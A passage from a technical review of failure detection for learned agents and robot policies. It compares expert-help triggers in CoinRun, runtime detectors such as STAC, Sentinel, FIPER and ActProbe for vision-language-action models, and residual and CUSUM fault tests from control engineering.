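Then they tested an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. At equal rates of asking, this agent did significantly better than agents using the action-based scores, and about as well as those using Deep SVDD. Random asking helps here because it spreads the questions over the whole level. If the coin is 100 steps from the start and the agent asks at random on 10% of steps, the expert controls about ten steps before the coin, but it controls none of them if the agent asks only when a score rises at the wall.

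Asking for help at random uses no information about the situation but can still improve on no help, so a warning score that only improves on no help has not been shown to detect anything. Deep SVDD on the agent's features is an example. It led the agent to ask for help throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

### What the agent's features left out

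To see how well asking the expert for help could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the expert should act. One helper received the raw image, and the other received the features from the agent's second-to-last layer. An operator could not normally train a helper this way, because it requires access to the new conditions, their rewards and the expert during training. The table shows how often each helper called on the expert.

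| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers did far better than every other method, including asking at random. The helper given raw images consistently called the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper given the agent's features tended to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often was and where the agent might otherwise jump over it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

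The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. A helper may fail to use a fact that its input contains, and the second helper's requests varied with the coin's presence, though that may only reflect where in a level coins come into view. Training a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in the image would be a more direct test. The argument from missing information is also limited, because even if the second helper's input contained no trace of the coin, it learned where help would be useful by using ledges as a substitute. A monitor does not always need to represent the cause of a failure, but this one needed rewards from the altered levels to learn that substitute.

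In another study of CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues compared an agent's estimates of future reward on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference to the estimates at any stage of a level. Yet the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin seems to have had some effect on its actions.

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examined a different network, trained on an earlier version of the game in which the coin was also at the end. In the third of its five convolutional layers, the researchers found a feature that responded to coins. At one point the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. Their method shows the images that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature that gives coins only a little weight can look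 like a coin detector. Still, a monitor that reads a middle layer may have access to information that the second-to-last layer lacks.

The same study shows why it is hard to prove that information is absent from a network. When the researchers edited the network to remove a feature for buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share rose to 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

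An agent can also have the wrong goal while its features represent the right one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway, even though 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. They then checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

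This is consistent with the claim that training preserves only information relevant to the reward, because the cheese's position varied within a five-by-five-square region during training and so did affect the reward. But pursuing the wrong goal is not enough on its own to show that a network lacks information.

### Information that is present but hard to extract

CoinRun is one game with one kind of change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison using its benchmark, YRC-Bench, which covers 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, a novice trained under one set of conditions works under another and can hand control to an expert at any step. The paper compares 23 methods for deciding when to do so.

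Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of the average reward the expert earns per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 points per step. A method's result combines its scores at several values of α. For methods with a threshold, the researchers had to choose it without seeing the expert or the new conditions. In their main approach, they ran a simulation on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert.

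No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random asking at a tuned rate again beat more elaborate methods in several. Scores based on the novice's logits, such as entropy and margin, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This seems to favour output-side signals, but YRC-Bench does not repeat the CoinRun experiment. Its CoinRun levels change from easy to hard, and the coin does not move to an unusual place. The researchers also ran Deep SVDD with its library's default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

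Another result from the same benchmark seems to favour the input side. As with the CoinRun helpers, the researchers trained coordination policies directly on the test conditions, and they varied the policies' inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, where an observation is a few symbols and the novice's features already contain most of the relevant information.

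Both results can hold because a policy trained on outcomes, like a supervised probe, can learn which departures from normal matter. Suppose an image consists of 4,096 independent values (64 × 64), each with a variance of 1, and a misplaced coin shifts 25 of them by 1. A novelty score that adds up all the squared deviations normally averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The coin raises it by 25 on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. A detector that adds up only those 25 values has an AUROC of 0.9998 on the same images.

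The novice's features cannot contain more information about the scene than the observation does, but they may encode the relevant part in a form that a simple threshold can use. This would explain why logits often beat a novelty detector when there are no labels from the new conditions, and why raw observations help once there are labels.

The same difficulty affects the outputs. In a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, a policy trained on the test conditions scored 0.83 using only the novice's action probabilities. The best method without such training scored 0.73. The probabilities contained useful information that thresholds on entropy or margin did not extract.

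A little extra information from the new conditions may be enough. Armstrong and colleagues had their CoinRun agent collect images, without any rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. A proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared these with the training images and proposed two possible goals, which were in effect to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

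### Does broad pretraining preserve more?

CoinRun agents learn to process images only from the game's reward, whereas vision-language-action models start from a network already trained on a wide range of pictures and text. Such a network needs to represent a bottle wherever it stands, so one might expect robot policies built on it to discard less visual information.

They often fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a test of robot policies under changed conditions, researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle used to be. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that policies asked for an absent object picked up whatever was there, often in more than 75% of attempts. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026),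 a policy grasped the requested fruit in only 3 of 18 attempts after researchers swapped it with another object.

These failures could mean that robot training erased the relevant information or that the policy no longer acts on it. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) found signs of erasure by comparing the robot policy OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named shape, colour, traffic sign or other symbol, while the original model answered questions about the same scenes. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category except colour. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it is useful for controlling a robot, which is what the argument about training predicts. However, the two models took different tests, and a policy that recognised a traffic sign but did not act on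 it would also fail. The paper's more direct evidence is that the internal representations of cups, bottles and knives formed separate clusters in the original model but overlapped in OpenVLA.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that a robot policy can represent which object it was asked for and still reach for another. They left the scene unchanged from training and asked four policies for a different object that was visible and within reach. In 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated attempts, the arm went for the object it had fetched from that scene in training. For two of the policies, linear probes trained on the internal representation of the instruction identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. This is a weak test of what the policy represents about the scene, because the instruction names the object. A probe could succeed even if the policy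 did not represent where the object was.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the moved-parcel case. They moved the requested object and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always went to the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

The researchers then measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly one part of a network's input draws on another. π0.5, π0 and π0-FAST were all built from the same broadly pretrained vision-language model, in which attention from an object's name followed the object to its new place. It still did so in π0.5, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability during general robot training, before they were trained on the test tasks.

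In π0.5 the instruction affects the action by two routes. One runs through the image, where the object's name is matched with its position, and the other runs directly from the words to the action. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never reached the object when they blocked the route through the image, but it succeeded 64 times when they blocked the direct route. The policy was already using the object's true position, but the direct route usually overrode this by pulling the arm towards its old position. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 successes in 200) because both routes led to the same place.

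Language models can also retain a usable representation of their surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes decoding a map of a grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. It points out that an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a faulty map.

A monitor for π0.5 could use the conflict between its two routes by raising an alarm when attention points to one place and the arm heads for another. Zhang and colleagues instead steered the arm by strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one, which raised the share of attempts that reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6% in a larger test. An alarm based on attention would not work for π0 or π0-FAST, because their attention from the object's name no longer follows the object. Their operator would need a separate system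 to find the object in the image.

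## Erratic actions in robots, and combining them with observations

Some failing robots jitter, or begin one movement and abandon it for another. A monitor can detect this erratic behaviour from the planned actions alone. But a robot arm that reaches for an object's old position may move as smoothly as one that is about to succeed, and detecting smooth mistakes requires a different signal. Several research groups have therefore combined action signals with other kinds. They disagree about which kind works best and whether one high score should be enough to raise an alarm.

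### Comparing overlapping plans

A policy that plans in action chunks makes more than one plan for the same moment. If each chunk covers 16 steps and the robot replans after 8, the second half of the old chunk and the first half of the new one cover the same 8 steps. The two plans should roughly agree if all is going well.

Comparing a single old plan with a single new one would cause false alarms at the pillar in case D, where the policy chooses left or right at random. Agia and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of plans. Their score, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), draws 32 or 256 chunks from the policy each time it replans and measures how far the new batch is from the old one. One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

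D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are the overlapping parts of two chunks from the old batch, and b and b′ come from the new batch. The function k measures similarity. It is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If left and right have a similarity of 0, the pillar gives these values:

| Old batch | New batch | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
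| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

In the first row the policy has not yet committed to a route, in the second it commits to one, and in the third it reverses. The monitor adds up D over the rollout, so a robot that commits once reaches 0.5 and one that reverses five times reaches 10. Conformal calibration on the final sums of successful rollouts gives the threshold. Because D is never negative, the sum never decreases, and the final sum is also the highest.

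The score can also react to events in the world. Agia and colleagues liken a policy that plans ahead to one with an internal model of what its actions will do. If the wheels slip on the waxed floor in case C, the next image will not fit the old plan, and the new plan may differ. But enough has to happen between plans for the score to react. In PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the score detected 95% of failures when the robot replanned every eight steps, 78% when it replanned every four and 61% when it replanned every two.

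### Erratic failures and steady mistakes

The robot in case B drives steadily past its parcel, so its successive plans agree and D stays near 0. Agia and colleagues designed their monitor, Sentinel, to account for this limitation. They divide failures into erratic ones, which STAC should detect, and failures of task progress, in which the robot acts consistently but stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place.

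To catch the second kind, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes its own questions about the video, answers them and decides whether the robot is failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. Each cell in the table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successful rollouts that passed without an alarm.

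| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both (Sentinel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 100% / 87% |
| Closing a box, progress failures | 65% / 97% | 88% / 89% | 96% / 86% |
| Covering a box, progress failures | 12% / 93% | 85% / 93% | 88% / 89% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

The covering task shows most clearly why a second detector is needed. The robot confidently put the blanket in the wrong place, and STAC missed 88% of the failures. The result with the real chair is less certain because it comes from only ten failed and ten successful rollouts.

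The vision-language models, all from 2024, were less dependable than the table suggests. GPT-4o passed about 90% of successful rollouts in the box-closing tests but only 5% on the covering task, where the researchers instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a majority vote over three prompts. An operator would have to find out in advance which model suits which task, though newer models may do better on both. The video was also essential, since GPT-4o judged every successful box-closing rollout a failure when given only the latest image. GPT-4o's answers took 14 seconds on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be acceptable for a robot that has merely stalled.

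STAC did well in a situation like case A, where the scene is new but the robot copes. In one test the researchers changed the size of the box, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. STAC raised no alarm on 93% of these successes. The researchers also tried three scores that measured the distance between an image's embedding and those from successful rollouts. One used the policy's own encoder, and the other two used separately trained image networks, which makes them input-side signals. All three raised an alarm on all of the successes. On PushT, however, a score of this type performed strongly because unfamiliar scenes happened to coincide with failure there.

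Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories, inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress, may not cover every failure. Agia's doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), keeps the same division.

### Nine scores from observations, actions or both

Xu and colleagues compared a wider range of signals using their framework, FAIL-Detect, which computes a score at each step and compares it with a threshold that varies over the rollout. None of the nine scores requires examples of failure.

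| Input | Score | The score is high when |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | logpZO | a flow network converts the observation into unusually large noise values |
| Observations | logpO | the same kind of network assigns the observation a low density |
| Observations | NatPN | a classifier of observation types has high epistemic uncertainty |
| Observations | CFM | the path from the observation to noise is strongly curved |
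| Observations | PCA-kmeans | the observation is far from 64 cluster centres |
| Actions | SPARC | the planned movement is jerky |
| Actions | STAC | successive plans disagree |
| Observations and actions | DER | a network that predicts actions from observations is uncertain |
| Observations and actions | RND | random network distillation has a large error on the pair |

Even the observation scores are output-side, because they use the policy's own image features.

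The main simulations covered four tasks, each in normal conditions and with the camera shifted 10 cm upwards partway through. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons. logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of them, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. logpZO came first in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures), STAC in 4 and RND in 2. On real robots, which folded towels and cleaned up spills, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

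These results favour observations partly because of how one of the accuracy measures is calculated. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Weighted accuracy multiplies the share of failures caught by the proportion of rollouts that succeed, so on a task where 98% of rollouts succeed, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.98. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO did particularly well on weighted accuracy, while RND achieved high balanced accuracy.

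STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO, so the researchers left it out of the real-robot tests. Its alarms also came late, nearly always after an average successful rollout would have ended.

The delay was partly due to the threshold. Xu and colleagues also tested STAC with a threshold that varied over time. On a task that involved placing a square nut on a peg, this reduced its average detection time from 352 steps to 119 and raised its weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. Detection became faster in all eight settings, but weighted accuracy improved in only five.

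Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned observation scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features. A high rank for an observation score therefore does not show that it detected what was wrong in the image.

### Embedding novelty and action entropy together

Römer and colleagues reasoned that novelty and uncertainty together would indicate failure better than either alone, since each also occurs in successful rollouts. Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same time.

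FIPER's first score is the error of random network distillation on the policy's embedding of the observation, so both of the signals it combines are output-side. The same method applied to raw camera images, which would be an input-side signal, did significantly worse.

The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how widely the possible plans are scattered. At each replanning step, the monitor draws between 30 and 256 chunks from the policy. For each future step i, it divides the space of planned gripper positions into cells and counts the share pᵢ꜀ of chunks that fall in each cell c:

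ACE = −Σᵢ Σ꜀ pᵢ꜀ log₂ pᵢ꜀

Suppose half the plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half 10 cm to the right. Each group fits into one cell, so the entropy for that step is 1 bit. If the plans were spread evenly over eight cells between those two points, the entropy would rise to 3 bits, but the variance would fall from 100 cm² to about 33 cm². Entropy is the better measure here because two clear options are usually harmless, while evenly spread plans suggest that the policy has no clear option.

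Entropy also avoids a weakness of STAC. When a robot commits to one of two routes, STAC registers a change (the 0.5 in the earlier example), whereas entropy falls. But if the demonstrations varied a lot, successful rollouts also have high entropy, so the threshold rises and the monitor may miss more failures.

FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd moment does not set off an alarm. The researchers tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. For each method, they chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best overall results across the five tasks. The table gives balanced accuracies.

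| Task | Test rollouts | Embedding novelty | Action entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

For comparison, logpZO averaged 0.69 and STAC 0.68. Action entropy did at least as well as embedding novelty on every task, and adding novelty raised its score by at most 0.01 on the simulated tasks. About four-fifths of the improvement in the average came from the chair task, which had only 20 test rollouts. The evidence for action entropy is therefore stronger than the evidence for combining it with novelty.

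### Both signals or either one

Römer and colleagues also tested raising an alarm when either score is high. The results depended heavily on the type of threshold. One type sets a separate limit for each step, which gives a successful rollout many chances to trigger a false alarm. The other uses conformal calibration to set a single limit for the whole rollout. Detection time is given as a share of the longest allowed rollout.

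| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both are high | One for the whole rollout | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Either is high | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Either is high | One for the whole rollout | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts fail. At these rates, with separate limits for each step, requiring both signals catches about 18 of the failures and raises 343 false alarms (35% of the 980 successful rollouts), so about one alarm in 20 is correct. Accepting either signal catches all 20 failures but raises 931 false alarms, so about one in 48 is correct. Requiring both with a single limit reduces the false alarms to about 127 but catches only 12 failures.

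Most of the test rollouts were in deliberately altered conditions, where successes are more likely to look suspicious. A robot in familiar surroundings would probably set off fewer false alarms. Even so, a warehouse could hardly justify stopping its robot 343 times to prevent 18 failures, unless the failures were very costly or someone could check an alarm in seconds. Römer and colleagues similarly suggest that early warnings may be worth extra false alarms in surgery, but that in a warehouse a misplaced object often does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

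Sentinel and FIPER use opposite rules because their detectors have different weaknesses. Sentinel's two detectors were designed for different failures, so requiring both to fire would lose most of the detections each one adds. Each also raised no alarm on roughly 90% or more of the successful rollouts in Sentinel's results table, so the combined false alarm rate is tolerable. FIPER's two scores, when used alone, raised no alarm on only 45% and 56% of successful rollouts. Both scores tended to be high together in failed rollouts, so requiring both removed many false alarms and few correct ones.

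Raising an alarm only when both scores exceed their limits also preserves any false alarm guarantee that either score has, because the combined alarm cannot sound more often than an alarm based on one score. This applies to the single limit, but FIPER's best results used separate limits, which have no such guarantee.

However, FIPER misses any failure that raises only one of the scores. A policy that reaches steadily for an object's old position may have an unusual embedding but low action entropy. The 91% detection rate suggests that such failures were rare in these tests, which used small policies trained on one task each. They may be more common in vision-language-action models, which often went confidently to the wrong object or place in the experiments with altered scenes.

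### A probe that reads the actions

STAC and FIPER have to run the policy many times at each replanning step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the chunk that the policy produces anyway. Their probe takes two numbers from it. The first is the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap:

consistency error = (1 / (M d)) Σ ‖old action − new action‖²

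M is the number of overlapping steps and d is the number of values in each action. If each action is a single number, and the old plan for two overlapping steps is (1, 1) while the new one is (1, −1), the consistency error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. The second number is the size of the whole chunk, √(Σ ‖action‖²), which is large when the policy commands big movements. A chunk with the actions 3 and 4 has a size of 5. Huang and colleagues expect small, smooth movements during normal progress and oversized corrections before a failure.

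The consistency error would also be large at the pillar if the policy sampled "left" first and "right" second. ActProbe can partly learn to discount such cases because it is a supervised probe, trained on up to 50 labelled rollouts per task, both successful and failed. It combines an LSTM with a small network that also receives the current values directly.

The probe also receives the time step and an embedding of the task description, so calling it a pure action-space detector is slightly misleading. The description strongly affects its performance. On a group of coffee-making tasks, the AUROC was 0.823 with the correct description, 0.628 with no description and 0.400 with that of an unrelated task.

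The main test measured how well detectors could predict failure from the first quarter of a rollout. The table gives AUROCs for ActProbe, a version of SAFE (a probe on the policy's activations), and a fast version of STAC that uses one chunk per step.

| Policy and simulated tasks | ActProbe, seen | SAFE, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE, unseen | Fast STAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, table-top tasks | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.652 |
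| OpenVLA, table-top tasks | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 | – |
| GR00T, short kitchen tasks | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, short kitchen tasks | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| π0.5, long kitchen tasks | 0.827 | 0.747 | – | – | – |

On unseen tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.738 and SAFE 0.648. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to activation probes learning details of their training tasks. The fast version of STAC supports this explanation, because it learns nothing from failures yet beat SAFE on unseen tasks with two of the three policies to which it applied.

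ActProbe led in seven of the nine comparisons, and both exceptions were on seen tasks. With OpenVLA, SAFE scored 0.809 against ActProbe's 0.763. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so the consistency error becomes the difference between successive actions, which measures jerkiness instead of a change of plan. With π0.5 on short kitchen tasks, ActProbe was sixth of eight methods, and another version of SAFE led with 0.749.

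The test may also slightly favour the probe. If successful rollouts end early, the first quarter of a failed rollout contains more steps than the first quarter of a successful one. A probe that receives the time step could use this difference.

Huang and colleagues also compared ActProbe with their own reproduction of FIPER, using π0.5 on short kitchen tasks. ActProbe scored 0.697 on seen tasks and 0.721 on unseen ones, while FIPER scored 0.670 and 0.710. ActProbe did only slightly better, even though it uses labelled failures and a task description and FIPER uses neither. However, FIPER needs many more runs of the policy.

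The strongest test of transfer used a real humanoid robot with a GR00T policy and an ActProbe probe that had both been trained in simulation on a different type of robot. The robot attempted two new tasks, picking up a pear and picking up a milk carton, 12 times each. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm on a failure or no alarm on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, SAFE in 5 and the fast version of STAC in 1.

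ActProbe did best of the three, but 11 out of 24 is a poor result. A monitor that always raised an alarm would be right on every failure, and one that never did would be right on every success, so at least one of them would be right in 12 or more of the 24 trials. The researchers had set the thresholds using only simulated rollouts, and a threshold that suits one robot may be useless on another. The trial therefore gives little support for using the probe on a new robot without recalibration.

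Huang and colleagues also used the probe during training to cut short simulated attempts that seemed bound to fail, retraining it as the policy improved. A policy reached its usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps, though part of the reduction came from starting a new attempt immediately after each success.

### Why the papers rank the signals differently

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains a probe on failed rollouts, but this probe reads the policy's internal representation of its actions. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when it puts the carrot down, so labelling every step of the rollout as a failure would mislabel the grasp. The training method instead requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one.

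| Method | What it scores | Needs failed rollouts | Chunks drawn per replanning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Action consistency and video | No | 32 or 256 |
| FAIL-Detect with logpZO | Policy features and robot state | No | 1 |
| FIPER | Policy features and action entropy | No | 30 to 256 |
| ActProbe | Action consistency and size | Yes | 1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Policy activations | Yes | 1 |

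The methods in the bottom two rows need labeled failures, so comparing one of them with a method from the top three rows partly measures the value of the labels. An operator with no record of failures cannot use the bottom two methods, however well they rank.

How a monitor accumulates a score can matter as much as the score itself. On PushT, Agia and colleagues found that STAC caught 95% of failures and passed more than 95% of successes. When Römer and colleagues tested STAC on rollouts that Agia's group had published for the same task, it caught only 49% of failures and passed 93% of successes. Agia's group added up the distances over the whole rollout, while Römer's group added up only the last 15 replanning steps. Römer's group also averaged over ten threshold settings, so the shorter window may not explain the whole difference.

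A running total also detects failures partly because failed rollouts last longer, which has little to do with consistency. Römer and colleagues found that totals worked much better on tasks where failures lasted longer than successes, and that they raised alarms late. But in the best version of their own method, FIPER, one window covered 50 replanning steps. No PushT rollout lasted longer than 38, so on that task the window was effectively a running total.

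Papers also use the same name for different signals. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues compute logpZO from policy features, whereas Huang and colleagues fit it to sequences of actions. Xu and colleagues apply random network distillation to both observations and actions, while Römer and colleagues apply it only to embedded observations. A low rank for logpZO in the ActProbe comparison is therefore not evidence against observation features.

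The ranking also depends on the type of policy. Park and colleagues tested many of these scores on OpenVLA under one protocol. On seen tasks, nearest-neighbour distance had a balanced accuracy of 0.758, STAC 0.665, logpZO 0.658 and action-chunk entropy 0.607. Random network distillation, one of the two best scores in the FAIL-Detect simulations, reached only 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and action-token entropy did no better. The FAIL-Detect simulations used small single-task policies, whose features vary less for reasons unrelated to failure. With a policy that handles many tasks, a novelty score may react to differences between tasks rather than to failure.

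Finally, the papers measure how well detectors work at different points in a rollout. In the ActProbe comparison, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.420 on unseen OpenVLA tasks, which is worse than guessing. But in Park and colleagues' test, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.639 on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. The ActProbe figure covers only the first quarter of each rollout, when many robots that will later fail have not yet done anything wrong.

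## Mismatch between an action and its result

In case C, the image of the waxed floor and the policy's steady command to drive forward are both ordinary. The wheels turn as usual, but the robot covers less ground than it normally does on that command. A transition signal measures this gap between the actual result and the predicted one.

Robot policies often do not check whether an action had the expected result. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how robot policies recover from failures, describes an arm that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. A model of the effect of lifting would have predicted that the bowl would rise with the gripper.

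### Residuals in control engineering

Control engineers detect faults by running a mathematical model alongside the machine. In the simplest case the model is linear:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

yₜ = C xₜ

Here x is the machine's state, u is the command and y is the sensor reading. The matrices A and B describe how the next state depends on the present state and the command, and C describes how the state appears in the readings. Engineers often cannot measure the whole state, so they use an observer, which keeps an estimate x̂ and corrects it with every reading:

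x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + L (yₜ − C x̂ₜ)

The term in brackets, the reading minus the predicted reading, is the residual. L determines how strongly the observer corrects itself. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) derives how the estimation error e = x − x̂ behaves in continuous time. The equivalent for separate time steps is

eₜ₊₁ = (A − LC) eₜ + fₜ

where f is the effect of a fault. If designers choose L so that repeated multiplication by A − LC shrinks any error to nothing, the residual dies away in a healthy machine, while a lasting fault can keep it away from zero.

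For the warehouse robot in a straight aisle, the state is its position and all three matrices can equal 1. Suppose the policy commands 1.0 m per step and the robot moves 0.6 m. With L = 1, the observer starts each prediction from the latest measured position, so the residual is −0.4 m at every step. With L = 0.5, the residual goes from −0.4 m to −0.6 m, then −0.7 m, and levels off at −0.8 m. With L = 0, the observer never corrects its estimate, so the gap grows without limit. Small errors would also accumulate, and a slightly worn wheel that caused an error of 1 cm per step would produce a gap of 1 m after 100 steps.

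Even a healthy machine has some residual because of sensor noise and small irregularities. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes the simplest test, which compares each residual separately with a threshold. Without a fault, the residuals mainly reflect noise, and a fault shifts their average. Engineers can use the distributions of residuals with and without a fault to weigh missed faults against false alarms.

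### Adding up small mismatches

A fault that shifts the residual only slightly may rarely cross such a threshold. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, therefore adds up the evidence. If dₜ is the distance by which the robot falls short at step t, the rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The slack k stops the sum from growing during normal operation, as *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains for the same rule. With k = 0.1 m and h = 1.0 m, the robot on the waxed floor gives these values:

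| Step | Commanded | Moved | Shortfall | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 (alarm) |

A single step with a shortfall of 0.9 m would raise the sum to 0.8 without triggering an alarm, and each normal step after that would lower it by 0.1. A permanent shortfall of 8 cm would never trigger an alarm, because it is smaller than the slack. To catch a robot that moves too far, the monitor needs a second sum for errors in the other direction.

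The advantage over single-step tests is greatest for small faults. Suppose the normal shortfall averages zero and varies independently from step to step, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Standard formulas then give these average waiting times:

| Test | Steps until a false alarm | Steps to detect a 0.4 m shortfall | Steps to detect a 0.2 m shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, threshold 0.6 m | 740 | 6 | 44 |
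| CUSUM, k = 0.1 m, h = 1.0 m | about 930 | 4 | 10 |

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) develops methods for tuning CUSUM to a chosen false alarm rate. The residuals come from a Kalman filter, an observer whose gain L depends on how noisy the machine and its sensors are. CUSUM also works when the predictions come from neural networks. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) describes engine faults that had only a small effect on any single reading. CUSUM detected them more reliably by accumulating the residuals.

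### Learning what an action should do

Nobody can write down a simple linear model of a crumpling towel. For such systems, researchers train a network on records of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. A widely used detector of this kind is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each of its M networks predicts a probability distribution over next states and draws K samples from it. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sample:

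zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖², taken over all M × K samples ŝ

If the samples for how far a robot will move are 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 m and it moves 0.6 m, the nearest sample is off by 0.35 m, so the score is 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Using the minimum distance allows for real randomness. If a parcel may tip to the left or the right, there will be samples on both sides, and either result gets a low score.

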